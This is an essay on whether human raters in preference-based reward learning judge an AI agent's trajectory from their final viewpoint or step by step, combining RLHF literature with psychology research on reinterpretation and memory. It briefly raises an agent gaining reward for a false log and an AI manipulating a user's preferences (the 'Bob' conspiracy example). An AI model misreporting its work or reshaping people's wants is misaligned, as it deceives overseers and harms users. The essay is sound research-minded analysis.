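# Do people judge a whole sequence of behaviour from their final viewpoint?

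## The question and a worked example

A person who judges a sequence of behaviour gives a verdict after the last step, but has usually been forming opinions since the first, and those opinions can change along the way. Psychologists study how the moments of an experience contribute to a judgement of the whole. The same problem arises in machine learning, because many AI systems learn what to do from people who compare or rate recordings of behaviour.

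Suppose a person watches an AI agent clear up a shared drive. The agent starts by deleting a folder that bears the name of a current project, which alarms the watcher. It then sorts some loose files. At the end it opens a log, from which the watcher learns that the folder was a duplicate and that the agent had compared it with the original, file by file, before deleting it. If someone now asks how well the agent did overall, the watcher could count the deletion as the harm it appeared to be at the time, or as the useful housekeeping it now appears to be. Or the watcher may not go back over the steps at all, and may answer from the fright and the good ending because those are the moments they remember best.

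A *trajectory* is a sequence of situations and actions that someone watches or reads as one whole. The person's *viewpoint*, written θ, is everything in them at a given moment that affects how they evaluate an action, including beliefs, wants and mood. A *momentary rating* is their evaluation of a step as it happens, and a *retrospective rating* is their single evaluation of the whole after it ends. They make a *final-viewpoint judgement* if they judge the whole by the value they see in each step at the end, and a *stepwise judgement* if they judge it by the values they gave the steps as they happened.

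### How a system learns from comparisons

An *annotator* is a person who compares or rates trajectories so that a system can learn from the answers. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled the approach up to large neural networks, on Atari games and simulated robots. The system acts, an annotator sees two short clips of what it did and picks the better one, and a program fits a *reward model*, a function that gives each step a score, so that the clips people preferred come out with the higher totals. The system meanwhile trains to collect as much of that score as it can, which yields new behaviour and new clips to compare. What ties scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry rule, which Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call the prevalent approach:

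P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score A − score B)))

The score of a trajectory is the sum of the scores of its steps. Two trajectories with equal scores each have an even chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 point raises the probability to about 0.73, and a lead of 3 points raises it to about 0.95. Fitting the reward model means finding the step scores that make the annotators' actual choices most probable. Christiano and colleagues liken the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

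The sum models the annotator as someone who values every step separately and then adds up the values without favouring any part of the clip. Christiano and colleagues say in a footnote that leaving out a discount for time models a person who is indifferent about when things happen, and that other choices would also be reasonable. Bewley and Lecue (2021) also use the unweighted sum in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, and say in an appendix that its advantage is simplicity and mathematical convenience rather than any well-evidenced psychology.

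The assumption is still in common use. The main experiments in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) replace human annotators with a program that prefers whichever trajectory has the higher summed reward. The paper also tested labels from a crowd of real people, and none of the methods predicted their choices well. It suggests that this was because different people wanted different things. That may be right, and the result isn't evidence that anyone's viewpoint changed while watching, but it does show that success with simulated annotators is weak evidence of success with real ones.

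### The conjecture about annotators

Reward learning normally treats a person's wants as fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that moves from state to state by taking actions and earns a reward at each step, and replace its single reward function with a family of functions R_θ, one for each viewpoint θ the person may come to hold (they call θ a "cognitive state"). The same step can now have different values under different viewpoints, so scoring the whole trajectory with a single number requires deciding which values to add up.

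Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding. Two of them match the judgements defined above. Write θt for the viewpoint at step t and θH for the viewpoint at the end of a trajectory of H steps:

Stepwise judgement: Σ R_θt(step t)

Final-viewpoint judgement: Σ R_θH(step t)

Both sums run over the same steps and differ only in the subscript. The stepwise sum uses the person's viewpoint at each step, while the final-viewpoint sum uses their final viewpoint for every step.

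In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues ask which of their eight objectives existing training methods come closest to. About the 2017 method they write that, if the clips are full trajectories and the annotator's preferences change while watching, "it seems plausible that they would retroactively evaluate the trajectory" from the point of view they hold at the end. The present question starts from this conjecture. The paper offers it as an assumption that helps to sort training methods, and reports no experiment on it. The paper also assumes that annotators approach each new trajectory with the same starting viewpoint, θ0, and form their opinion action by action from there.

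The paper also lists a motive for wanting final-viewpoint judgements, which is that people generally refine their wants and evaluations over time, so the retrospective evaluation is the best one available. Carroll and colleagues put this motive in a column headed "potentially flawed". Someone could fully accept it as a reason to prefer such judgements and still doubt that annotators supply them.

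The conjecture requires the clips to be full trajectories. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, each clip lasted one to two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds on an average comparison. It is hard to see how anyone would change their mind about a simulated robot in that time. Read strictly, then, the conjecture concerns annotators who judge longer clips, not those in the experiments that introduced the method.

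*OSReward* (2026) collects human verdicts on agents that operate a computer, a case close to the folder example. Each annotator reads the entire trajectory, including every screenshot, thought and action, before marking it as a success or a failure. Three annotators judge each trajectory independently, and if they disagree, two senior reviewers examine it together and decide. An annotator could well be alarmed by one screenshot and reassured twenty screenshots later. The verdicts alone don't show whether that happened or how the alarm affected the judgment.

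Carroll and colleagues extend the idea to chatbots. A user who gives a whole conversation one thumbs-up or thumbs-down after it ends would be rating every turn from their final viewpoint. Carroll and colleagues also apply the idea to a single answer, treating each word fragment as a step that may shift the reader's view. They concede that this stretches the notion of a changing preference.

Kaufmann and colleagues point out that whole trajectories give the human more context but make it harder to work out which steps led to the verdict. Shorter segments ease that problem, but a person who sees only part of a trajectory may judge it by how they expect it to continue. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that evaluators often prefer an unfinished segment when they can imagine a favourable continuation. Someone who sees only the deletion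 of the folder has to guess at the rest, and that guess affects the rating. A fair test of the conjecture therefore needs trajectories that run to their end.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses full trajectories, partly to avoid this kind of trouble with segments. But its annotators are simulated, and they prefer the trajectory with the larger sum of rewards. They have no viewpoint that could change, so the results are not evidence for or against the conjecture.

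### Which values, and how much weight

When people say that somebody "judged it by the ending", they may mean either of two things. They may mean that the person looked back at all the steps and saw them in the light of the ending. Or they may mean that the last step dominated the verdict and the others hardly mattered. The difference is plain if the verdict has this form:

verdict = Σ w_t × R_θ(step t)

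Judging a sequence requires choosing a viewpoint θ, which determines the value of each step, and weights w_t, which determine how much each step contributes. Final-viewpoint judgement is a claim about θ, so it doesn't require all the weights to be 1, as they are in both sums in the previous part.

The peak-end rule, the finding that retrospective ratings follow the most intense moment and the last moment, is a claim about the weights. *PREFAB* (2026), a study of how people annotate their own emotions, contrasts these two moments with the overall average of an experience. Under the rule, most steps get a weight near zero. This leaves open whether the most intense moment enters with the value it had at the time or the value the person would give it now. The watcher in the opening case might remember the deletion vividly as a fright, or just as vividly as a false alarm.

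A changing viewpoint does not by itself imply final-viewpoint judgement either. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, model an annotator with a hidden state that builds up during the viewing, for example a mood. The reward for each step depends on the step and on the hidden state as it stands then, and the rewards add up to the verdict:

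G = Σ R(s_t, a_t, h_(t+1)), where h_(t+1) = δ(h_t, s_t, a_t)

Here s_t and a_t are the situation and the action, h is the hidden state, and δ is the rule for updating it at each step. An early fright can lower the value of everything that follows, but later good news cannot change the value of the fright. The person judges each step in turn, from a viewpoint that changes along the way. Early and colleagues tested whether their models could recover such hidden states from artificial labels, with some success, but they did not test whether people judge this way.

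Changing one of the two choices can accidentally disturb the other. Bewley and Lecue worried that the peak-end rule would distort their annotators' answers, so they looped the videos endlessly and set no time limit, hoping people would review all parts many times. This may well even out the weights. But on the second loop, an annotator sees the first step already knowing how the video ends. The value of the step "when it happened" can then mean at least two things, one of which is close to its value from the final viewpoint.

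### Four trajectories

The ratings in this example are invented, only to show that choosing values and choosing weights are separate choices. Trajectory A is the agent with the folder. Its first step is the deletion, which the watcher values at −4 on seeing it and at +2 after learning the reason from the log. The other two steps keep their values. In B, C and D, the watcher learns nothing that would change the value of any step.

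| Trajectory | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, momentary values | −4 | 1 | 3 |
| A, as seen at the end | +2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 4 |

An annotator has to choose between A and B, and then between C and D. With equal weights, the score is the sum of the three steps. In the peak-end version, the score is the average of the last step and the most intense step, meaning the one furthest from zero.

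| Weights and values | A | B | C | D | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, momentary values | −4 + 1 + 3 = 0 | 3 | 6 | 5 | B and C |
| Equal weights, revised values | 2 + 1 + 3 = 6 | 3 | 6 | 5 | A and C |
| Peak and end, momentary values | (−4 + 3) / 2 = −0.5 | 1 | 2 | (4 + 4) / 2 = 4 | B and D |
| Peak and end, revised values | (3 + 3) / 2 = 3 | 1 | 2 | (4 + 4) / 2 = 4 | A and D |

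Each of the four combinations leads to a different pair of choices. The choice between A and B depends only on whether the annotator has revised the value of the deletion. C and D contain nothing to revise, so the choice between them depends on the weights.

The Bradley–Terry rule turns the gaps into probabilities. With equal weights and momentary values, A trails B by 3 points, so P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(3)), or about 0.05. With equal weights and revised values, A leads by 3 points and the probability is about 0.95. Changing the value of one step, the deletion, reverses the expected preference. A smaller change would also reverse it, because with equal weights A overtakes B once the value of the deletion rises above −1. An annotator who is still mildly annoyed about the deletion could therefore prefer A.

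The table covers only two ways of weighting the steps. An annotator could instead revise nothing but give the last step far more weight than the first. A then scores higher than B whenever step 3 has more than two and a half times the weight of step 1. If only the last step counts, A scores 3 and B scores 1, even though the annotator still rates the deletion at −4. So a preference for A over B does not prove that the annotator reassessed the earlier steps.

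The other pair helps distinguish the two explanations. Suppose an annotator judges by momentary values, with weights that never fall from one step to the next. If they weight the ending heavily enough to choose A, they will also choose D over C, since D has the better ending. Choosing A and C would therefore be more informative in a real experiment, because such an annotator could not give both answers, while choosing A and D would leave both explanations open.

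The watcher's momentary value for step 3 might also include relief at finding out that nothing has gone wrong. If that relief raised step 3 from 3 to 9, the stepwise total for A would be −4 + 1 + 9 = 6, the same total that final-viewpoint judgement gives. The choice between A and B could not then distinguish the two explanations. Only ratings of the single steps could, because relief would raise the value of the last step, whereas final-viewpoint judgement would raise the value of the deletion.

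### Learning a fact and coming to want something else

In the folder example, the watcher's viewpoint changes because they learn a fact. Their wish for the project's files to be safe doesn't change. If the log had come before the deletion, they would have given the deletion +2 straight away.

In a second version of the story, there is no duplicate, and the files are gone for good. But as the agent works on, the watcher comes to enjoy the sight of an empty drive, and by the end no longer cares about the old project. The watcher's score for the deletion again goes from −4 to +2, and every sum in the tables stays the same. The two cases are still very different, because in the second the watcher at step 1 would have said −4 even if they had known every fact about the folder and the future. The later self wants different things, which the earlier self might find appalling.

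θ covers both kinds of change, and Carroll and colleagues intend it to. They think it strange to call it a change in someone's reward function when only the person's beliefs about the world have changed. Still, they keep the two together, on the ground that current methods of reward learning do not separate them: a reward model fits whatever moved the annotator, whether that was a belief, a want, a passing mood or an empty stomach. Many real cases are mixtures anyway. One of the toy examples in their paper has an AI system that can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Before the change he values being shown such material at −100, and afterwards at +100. Bob has presumably acquired new beliefs as well as new tastes, and it would be hard to say how much of the shift belongs to each.

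Separating the two requires deciding what should count. Carroll and colleagues mention the option of valuing each step as the person would if their beliefs were correct. If the log is true, this method and the final viewpoint both give the deletion +2. If the log is false and there never was a copy, the watcher, who believes the log, still ends at +2, but with correct beliefs they would put the deletion back at −4. Training on final-viewpoint judgements would reward the agent as much for the false log as for the true one. When the person's wants have changed, rather than their beliefs, no fact about the folder could be used to check the final viewpoint in this way.

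## The view that the final viewpoint judges every step

The simplest reason to expect a final-viewpoint judgement is that, when asked for an overall verdict, the watcher of the shared drive forms it all at once, using what they believe after reading the log. A stepwise judgement would put the deletion at −4, the value the watcher gave it when they believed the project was gone. They can remember having believed this, but they can't believe it again, so they can't see the deletion as they did then.

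Later events can also change what an earlier act was, or at least how it can correctly be described. Once a watcher has learned from the log that the folder was a spare copy, still counting the −4 would mean holding a loss against the agent that the watcher knows never happened. Even a watcher who remembered their alarm perfectly would have reason to drop it from the total. This differs from outcome bias, in which someone rates the same decision more highly because it happened to turn out well. Here the watcher is correcting a mistake about what the agent did.

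This second reason applies only when the watcher has learned something. If they have instead come to like an empty drive, the deletion is still the same act, and only the first reason applies.

The first reason is incomplete, though, because someone can judge a sequence at the end without using the values they hold then. They may remember thinking "that was terrible" and count that reaction. Or they may have kept a rough running score that already includes their alarm at step 1, so they don't need to recall the viewpoint that produced it. Whether annotators judge retroactively, as Carroll and colleagues thought plausible, therefore depends on whether people reassess earlier steps when they learn something new, and on how much of their earlier reactions they keep. Researchers have studied both, mostly while investigating other questions.

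### A film with a twist

*Neural representations of naturalistic events are updated* (Zadbood, Nastase and colleagues, 2022) used the film *The Sixth Sense*, in which a child psychologist treats a boy who claims to see ghosts. The final scene reveals that the psychologist died before the story began and is a ghost. His earlier scenes therefore make sense whether viewers take him to be alive or a ghost.

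The analysis covers 57 people who watched a roughly hour-long cut of the film in a brain scanner. The twist group (19 people) saw the reveal at the end, followed by a text that explained it. The spoiled group (18 people) read the secret early in the film. The no-twist group (20 people) saw a version that stopped before the reveal, when the doctor seemed to have cured the boy. So the twist group watched the film with the same beliefs as the no-twist group, but looked back on it with the same knowledge as the spoiled group.

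Afterwards everyone watched the first few seconds of each of 18 scenes and described aloud what happened in the scene. Four raters who did not know which group each speaker was in scored every description from 1 (purely the doctor reading) to 5 (purely the ghost reading). The twist group averaged 3.16, the no-twist group 1.65 and the spoiled group 2.72. The twist and no-twist groups differed by about twice the pooled standard deviation, a very large effect, but the difference between the twist and spoiled groups was not statistically significant. People who learned the secret at the end described the earlier scenes much as people did who had known it almost from the start.

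On this scale, however, 3 means an even balance between the two readings. Most people in the twist group gave both readings for many scenes, typically as "Initially I thought that… but now I know that…". This weakens the argument that people can't access their earlier viewpoints, since they could still report how they had first interpreted a scene, even if they no longer believed that interpretation.

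Participants were also told to give the most accurate interpretation of each scene in light of everything they had learned from the film, which amounts to asking for the final viewpoint. Their descriptions therefore show that people can reinterpret earlier events when asked to, but not that they do so unasked when they give one verdict on the whole.

Zadbood and colleagues also used brain data to test whether the new reading changes how the brain represents an earlier scene during recall. They focused on the default mode network, a set of regions involved in remembering, imagining and making sense of other people's minds. They divided the network into 24 parts and obtained one spatial pattern of activity in each part for each person and scene. They then correlated each twist-group member's pattern with the average pattern of another group for the same scene. If the patterns depend on how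 people understand a scene, the twist group's patterns should resemble the no-twist group's during viewing and move towards the spoiled group's during recall.

The main comparisons used seven critical scenes, those whose meaning the twist changes most. Raters identified six. The researchers added the seventh, in which the doctor and the boy first meet, because participants' descriptions of it drew heavily on the twist.

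| Comparison | Where the effect appeared |
|---|---|
| During viewing, the twist group is closer to the no-twist group than to the spoiled group | Dorsal and lateral prefrontal cortex, left precuneus, left retrosplenial cortex, left angular gyrus, parts of temporal cortex |
| During recall, the twist group is closer to the spoiled group than to the no-twist group | Ventromedial prefrontal cortex, right precuneus, right superior temporal cortex |
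| The twist group's recall is closer than the no-twist group's recall to the spoiled group's viewing | Left angular gyrus, left dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, right middle temporal cortex |
| The twist group's recall is closer to the spoiled group's viewing than to the twist group's own viewing | Nowhere after correction for multiple tests; weak effects in left angular gyrus, left frontal pole and right anterior temporal cortex |

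The comparison in the last row is the most demanding. If the ghost reading had replaced the doctor reading, the twist group's memory of a scene should be closer to the experience of people who watched it knowing the secret than to the twist group's own experience of watching it. Zadbood and colleagues take the weak result to mean that participants generally did not fully update and retained some of the doctor reading. They also checked whether people who spoke more about the twist showed a greater change in their brain patterns. The correlation in the right precuneus was 0.62, but it was not significant after correction either.

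The shift from viewing to recall was larger in the critical scenes than in the other eleven. This fits the idea that people reinterpret the scenes the news affects and leave the others mostly unchanged. The researchers found no comparable shift during recall in brain regions that handle vision and bodily movement.

These results come from one film, and people were not assigned to groups fully at random, because those who already knew something of the twist could join the spoiled group. More fundamentally, the study measured how people understood the scenes. Nobody rated anything as good or bad, whereas an annotator has to say how much they liked what they saw.

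### First impressions that reverse

In *Can We Undo Our First Impressions?*, Mann and Ferguson (2015) studied evaluations directly in seven experiments. Participants read about a man called Francis West, who breaks into his neighbours' houses, does a lot of damage and carries off precious things from the bedrooms. They came to dislike him. Some then learned that the houses were on fire and that the precious things were children trapped inside.

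That detail turned participants' impression of him from negative to positive, both in what they said about him and in their implicit evaluations, which are quick, spontaneous reactions that researchers infer from a computer task without asking for an opinion. The impressions of participants who never received the detail did not reverse.

Mann and Ferguson tested whether a good ending has this effect simply because it is good. They gave other participants a story in which West instead jumps onto subway tracks to save a baby from an approaching train. Readers in a pilot test had rated this act as positively as the rescue from the fire, according to *Can We Undo Our First Impressions*, Mann's article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. But the subway rescue shifted the implicit impression of West much less, and the impression stayed negative.

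Suppose, for illustration, that a reader rates the break-ins at −4 and either rescue at +3. A reader who simply adds the rescue to the earlier rating arrives at −1 in both versions. A reader who reconsiders the break-ins still arrives at −1 in the subway version, because saving a baby there doesn't change what happened in the houses. In the fire version, the −4 disappears because the break-ins were the rescue, so the total is positive. The reported pattern matches the reader who reconsiders the break-ins.

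Relief is a possible rival explanation. The pilot test matched the two acts for how good they were, but readers discover that they had been wrong about West only when they learn of the fire, and that discovery may be pleasant. Two further results make it less likely that relief explains the whole effect. The revised evaluations were still present three days later. And the more a participant reported that the new detail had changed the meaning of the earlier story, the more their implicit evaluation changed, even after accounting for how much thought they had given the information in general.

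The reversal also took some effort, since it emerged only when participants had at least moderate mental resources available. An annotator who is tired or working through a long queue may therefore learn the fact at the end of a trajectory but fail to reread the earlier steps in light of it.

The contrast between fire and subway concerns implicit evaluations, but an annotator states a judgement, and revising a stated judgement may require less re-reading of the earlier evidence. *Easier Done than Undone… by Some of the People, Some of the Time*, a study of preferences between groups, found that the chance to reassess the original evidence was essential for revising implicit evaluations but less important for explicit ones. People can change a stated verdict because they accept that it was wrong, without working out what each earlier item now means, even when a correction doesn't change their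 implicit reactions.

*Updating Implicit Impressions* describes doubts about whether the Affect Misattribution Procedure, the main implicit measure in this line of research, captures unintended responses at all. The 2015 experiments found the reversal on more than one measure, so a flaw in any single measure is less likely to explain it.

An impression can also reverse without any earlier act changing its meaning. Cone and Ferguson (2014), in *He Did What?*, showed in six experiments that a single new fact can reverse an impression if people think it reveals a lot about someone's true nature. Mann and Ferguson (2016), in *How Does Reinterpretation Influence Our First Impressions?*, give the example of a person whom participants liked until they learned that he had molested a child. His earlier kindnesses may look just as kind as before and still count for almost nothing. In terms of the weighted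 verdict, one step now has enormous weight. Good news seems less able to reverse an impression. When participants learned that someone they moderately disliked had donated a kidney to a child he didn't know, their bad implicit impression weakened but did not reverse.

Mann, Kurdi and Banaji (2019), in *How effectively can implicit evaluations be updated?*, put a further limit on the reinterpretation account. In four experiments with 2,124 participants in total, they created a bad impression of a stranger by repeatedly pairing the stranger with screams, then described the stranger's good behaviour. Implicit evaluations improved whether or not the description explained the earlier pairings, so people don't always need to reinterpret old evidence to change their minds. However, the screams were not something the stranger did, so the result doesn't show how people treat an earlier act that acquires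 a new meaning.

Even a successful reinterpretation may leave part of the first interpretation in place. *Reinterpreting Negative Behaviors* (Korkmaz and Ferguson, 2022), a conference poster on two experiments, tested reactions to people who did harm in order to save someone. Reinterpretation reversed the implicit evaluations but did not change the association with threat. Korkmaz and Ferguson treat this as a trace of the initial information. It might equally be a sensible final view, since a man who smashes his way into houses for a good reason is still capable of doing so.

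### How people remember what they felt

To judge a sequence step by step from memory, a watcher has to recall how each step struck them at the time. Levine tested this kind of memory in *Reconstructing memory for emotions*, after Ross Perot abruptly left the race for US president in July 1992. She asked 227 of his supporters that month how they felt, and 147 of them recalled those feelings in November, after he had rejoined the race. Supporters who now viewed Perot favourably remembered more hope and less anger than they had reported in July. Those who had turned against him remembered less hope than they had reported, but recalled their anger in full.

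*Remembering Facts versus Feelings in the Wake of Political Events* (Levine, Murphy and colleagues, 2021) repeated the design on a larger scale. About two days after the 2016 US presidential election, 571 people rated from 1 to 9 how happy, angry and scared they felt about the result. Nearly six months later, they rated their current feelings and what they remembered feeling in that first week.

The direction of the errors depended on how people's feelings had changed since the election. Those who had become more negative about the result remembered more anger and fear, and less happiness, than they had reported. Those who had become more positive made the opposite errors, and those whose feelings had stayed the same showed little bias. The size of this bias differed between the three emotions (partial eta squared = 0.27). This effect accounted for 27% of the variation left after removing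 what the other variables explained, which is large by the usual standards. The average errors across the whole group were tiny by comparison. People overestimated their anger by 0.28 points (d = 0.09) and underestimated their fear by 0.30 (d = 0.10) and their happiness by 0.17 (d = 0.06).

The design probably exaggerates somewhat how much current feelings influence memory. Levine and colleagues calculated the memory error as remembered feeling minus original feeling, and the change in feeling as current feeling minus original feeling. Both calculations subtract the same original rating. If someone happened to tick too high a number in November, both differences come out too low, which creates some association between them even if current feelings have no influence on memory.

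In the same study, people's memories closely matched their original ratings, but this is only weak evidence against reconstruction because most people's feelings about the election had not changed much. On a combined scale from −8 to 8, agreement was about 91%, an average error of roughly one and a half points. From the reported mean and spread of the change, we can calculate that someone who ignored the past and repeated their present feelings would have scored at least 83% on average.

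The sample included 33 people with highly superior autobiographical memory, a rare ability to recall personal and public events from decades ago in detail. They answered 62% of factual questions about the election campaign correctly, compared with 51% for the other participants, but were no better at remembering their feelings. Similarly, an annotator who could list every action in a trajectory might still be unable to say how bad a particular one had seemed at the time.

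These surveys recorded changes in people's opinions but did not cause them. Experiments on memories of parents come closer to causing such changes. *Reappraising a Parent can Occur With Non-suggestive Questions* builds on earlier experiments in which changing adults' current appraisals of a parent then changed how they remembered the love they had felt as children.

However, childhood and an election six months ago are both distant events. Levine and colleagues explain the bias by arguing that as people forget the original episode, they fill the gap with what they think now. If they are right, the bias should be weak in annotators, who usually answer within minutes of the step that alarmed them and have had little time to forget. A different error may also counteract it, because *Depression history and memory bias for specific daily emotions* notes that people often remember past emotions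 as stronger than they were. The watcher of the shared drive might remember their fright as milder than it was because the folder turned out to be safe, or as worse than it was because people tend to exaggerate past emotions.

### From re-read steps to a verdict on the whole

A watcher who judges from the final viewpoint judges every step, including those that caused no trouble. If the news doesn't affect a step, such as sorting the loose files, this does no harm, because the value the watcher gave the step at the time still holds.

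This view has trouble with steps that the news should affect but that the person never revisits. Suppose someone watches an agent delete ten folders and scores each deletion −1. A log at the end then shows that all ten folders were duplicates, which makes each deletion worth +1. Revising every score would change the total from −10 to +10. But if the watcher thinks of only three deletions and revises those, the total is 3 − 7 = −4, so the verdict is still negative even though the watcher fully accepts the log.

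None of these experiments can show which of the three totals is most realistic. Zadbood and colleagues showed their participants the opening of every scene, so nobody had to think of a scene unaided. Mann and Ferguson used a short story in which a single detail explained nearly everything West had done. An annotator at the end of a long trajectory has no such help, unless the interface sends them back to the earlier steps.

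People could also reinterpret more of the earlier steps than the facts justify. In *The Coherence Effect*, Simon, Stenstrom and Read describe research on complex decisions in which people, as they approach a conclusion, come to see the considerations for it as stronger and those against it as weaker. If people judge trajectories the same way, a watcher who is coming to think well of the agent might also start to see its sorting of the loose files as rather skilful, although the log doesn't show whether it was.

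In the coherence effect, people's judgments of the parts and their overall conclusion influence each other. This makes it hard to test whether people reach a verdict by adding up their judgments of each step if they are only asked about the steps at the end. Readers who have decided that Francis West is a hero will presumably rate his break-ins highly. Those ratings may add up to the overall verdict even if the readers reached the verdict first and based the ratings on it.

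## The view that judgement is built up step by step

A person who watches an agent work for twenty minutes usually has an opinion of it after two minutes. According to the rival view, the person keeps updating this opinion while watching, and the final verdict is the opinion they hold when asked. In the shared drive example, the observer never has to reconsider the deletion. It was added to their running opinion as −4, and later good news doesn't change that value.

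### Judging along the way and judging from memory

Hastie and Park (1986), in *The Relationship Between Memory and Judgment*, distinguished two ways of judging. In online judgement, people evaluate each piece of information as it arrives and keep the updated result. In memory-based judgement, they have no opinion ready when someone asks for one, so they recall what they can and judge from that.

If people judge from memory, their verdicts should match what they recall, so someone who remembers mainly an agent's mistakes should rate it badly. People who judge online, as they go along, may hold a firm opinion but remember few of the reasons for it. According to *Trade-offs between remembering and online evaluation in retrospective evaluation* (Mason, Ward and colleagues, 2026), Hastie and Park expected people to rely on memory mainly when they could not evaluate online, for example because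 they did not know that they would have to judge anything. Annotators know that they will have to judge, because their instructions mention the comparison or rating before the first step appears, so the theory predicts that they judge online. This is probably the best general reason to expect stepwise judgement from them.

Online judgement also makes later revision harder. According to Beauvois and Cambon (1997), people may remember an intermediate judgement but not the information that led to it. To say afterwards how much one item mattered, they would have to retrieve a whole chain of such judgements. It is easier to rely on a theory of how such an item usually affects people.

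Suppose the watcher of the shared drive keeps only a running total, which stands at −4 + 1 = −3 before the log appears. The log shows that the deletion was worth +2. The watcher should therefore add 6 to correct the total, but to know this they must remember that they first scored the deletion at −4. If they remember only that they have a low opinion of the agent, they have to guess the correction. If they guess 3, and then add 3 for the last step itself, they end at 3, halfway between the stepwise total of 0 and the fully revised total of 6.

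Judging online differs from judging stepwise, because the first concerns when people evaluate and the second concerns which values enter the verdict. A careful watcher could keep a running opinion and still correct it as soon as they read the log. Mason and colleagues also mention earlier experiments in which participants relied on memory rather than judging online, even though they knew an evaluation was coming.

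### The belief-adjustment model

Hogarth and Einhorn gave the running opinion a mathematical form in 1992, in *Order Effects in Belief Updating*:

S_k = S_(k−1) + w_k[s(x_k) − R]

Here S_k is the person's opinion after item k, on a scale from 0 to 1, and S_(k−1) is their opinion just before it. The person gives item x_k the value s(x_k) when it arrives and compares that value with a reference point, R. The weight w_k, between 0 and 1, determines how far the comparison moves their opinion.

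R depends on the task. When people are deciding whether each item counts for or against a claim, R is 0 and s(x_k) runs from −1 to +1. When they are estimating a level, such as a typical price, R is their current opinion S_(k−1), so an item raises the estimate only if its value is above the current estimate.

In the first kind of task, the weight depends on how much room the opinion has to move. For a bad item, w_k is proportional to S_(k−1), and for a good item it is proportional to 1 − S_(k−1). The same bad item therefore lowers a high current opinion, or "anchor", more than a low one. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues, in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, describe this as one of the model's central hypotheses.

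Suppose an agent does three unrelated things. It loses a file (−0.6), sorts a folder (+0.2) and finds a document that a colleague had given up on (+0.6). The watcher's belief that the agent works well starts at 0.5. For simplicity, w_k equals S_(k−1) for bad items and 1 − S_(k−1) for good ones.

| Order of steps | After the first | After the second | After the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses file, sorts, finds document | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.20 | 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.2 = 0.36 | 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.6 = 0.74 |
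| Finds document, sorts, loses file | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80 | 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.84 | 0.84 − 0.84 × 0.6 = 0.34 |

The watcher's final judgement after the same three steps is 0.74 or 0.34, depending on their order. The lost file lowers the judgement by 0.30 if it comes first and by 0.50 if it comes last. This is a recency effect, which the model predicts for mixed evidence when people answer after every item. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) tested this prediction and found recency when items pointed in different directions. The effect was larger when the items were further apart in value, and it persisted even when participants had been trained on the task.

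Under the model, people who answer only once, at the end, may instead take the first of a few simple items as their starting point and make a single adjustment for all the others together. In the example, the watcher who first sees the lost file starts at 0.20. If the other two steps count as their average, +0.4, the watcher ends at 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.4 = 0.52. In the reverse order, the watcher starts at 0.80, the other two steps average −0.2, and the result is 0.80 − 0.80 × 0.2 = 0.64. The order with the good beginning now leads to the higher judgement, which is a primacy effect.

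Hogarth and Einhorn expected this only for simple material. When items are complicated, people find it too hard to remember them all and combine them later, so they update their opinion after each one without being asked, and the later items again carry more weight. In a very long series, their attention fades, which favours the early items again. An annotator who reads through an agent's screenshots and actions answers only once, but the material is complicated. The model would therefore predict that annotators update their opinion as they read and give extra weight to the ending, unless the trajectory is long enough for their attention to fade.

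In this formula, as in the hidden-state model of Early and colleagues, later items can outweigh x_1 but cannot change the value s(x_1) it was first given.

People may not build up their judgements strictly step by step. In experiments on how beliefs develop as information accumulates, the economist Sarnoff found that participants process signals together. If people consider earlier evidence alongside the new, they can reinterpret the earlier evidence.

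### Sequences of numbers

The second version of the model, with R equal to the current opinion, produces an exact average if w_k is 1/k. A person who sees the numbers 20, 60 and 40 moves from 20 to 20 + (60 − 20)/2 = 40, and then to 40 + (40 − 40)/3 = 40. They need to know only the current average and how many numbers they have seen. Mason and colleagues investigated whether people update an average in roughly this way or work from the numbers they remember.

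Their participants saw sequences of seven two-digit numbers, shown one number at a time. The numbers were amounts in a fictitious currency, Galactic Credits, and a sequence was worth the average of its numbers. In the evaluation task, participants bid for the sequence out of an allowance of 100 credits. The computer then drew a random price, and anyone who had bid more bought the sequence at that price. The best strategy is to bid exactly what you think the sequence is worth, and the researchers explained this to everyone. In the memory task, participants had 15 seconds to type in as many of the numbers as they could, and earned 10 credits for each correct one.

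The analysis of Experiment 1 included 135 of 150 participants. One group knew they would only bid, another knew they would only recall the numbers, and a third found out which task they would do after each sequence ended. People who knew they would only recall remembered 61% of the numbers, compared with 50% for those who had to be ready for either task. The third group seems to have used some of its attention to evaluate the numbers as they appeared.

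Mason and colleagues simulated what the undecided group could have earned by concentrating on the numbers and working out each bid afterwards. They took the recall patterns of people who only had to remember the numbers, applied them to the sequences the undecided group had to price, and averaged the numbers that would have been recalled. The simulated strategy earned 48.95 credits, while the real participants earned 39.86. The analysis was exploratory, and nobody in the experiment had tried the strategy, but it suggests that people update as they go even when this isn't the best use of their attention. Mason and colleagues consider a general preference for online updating as one explanation.

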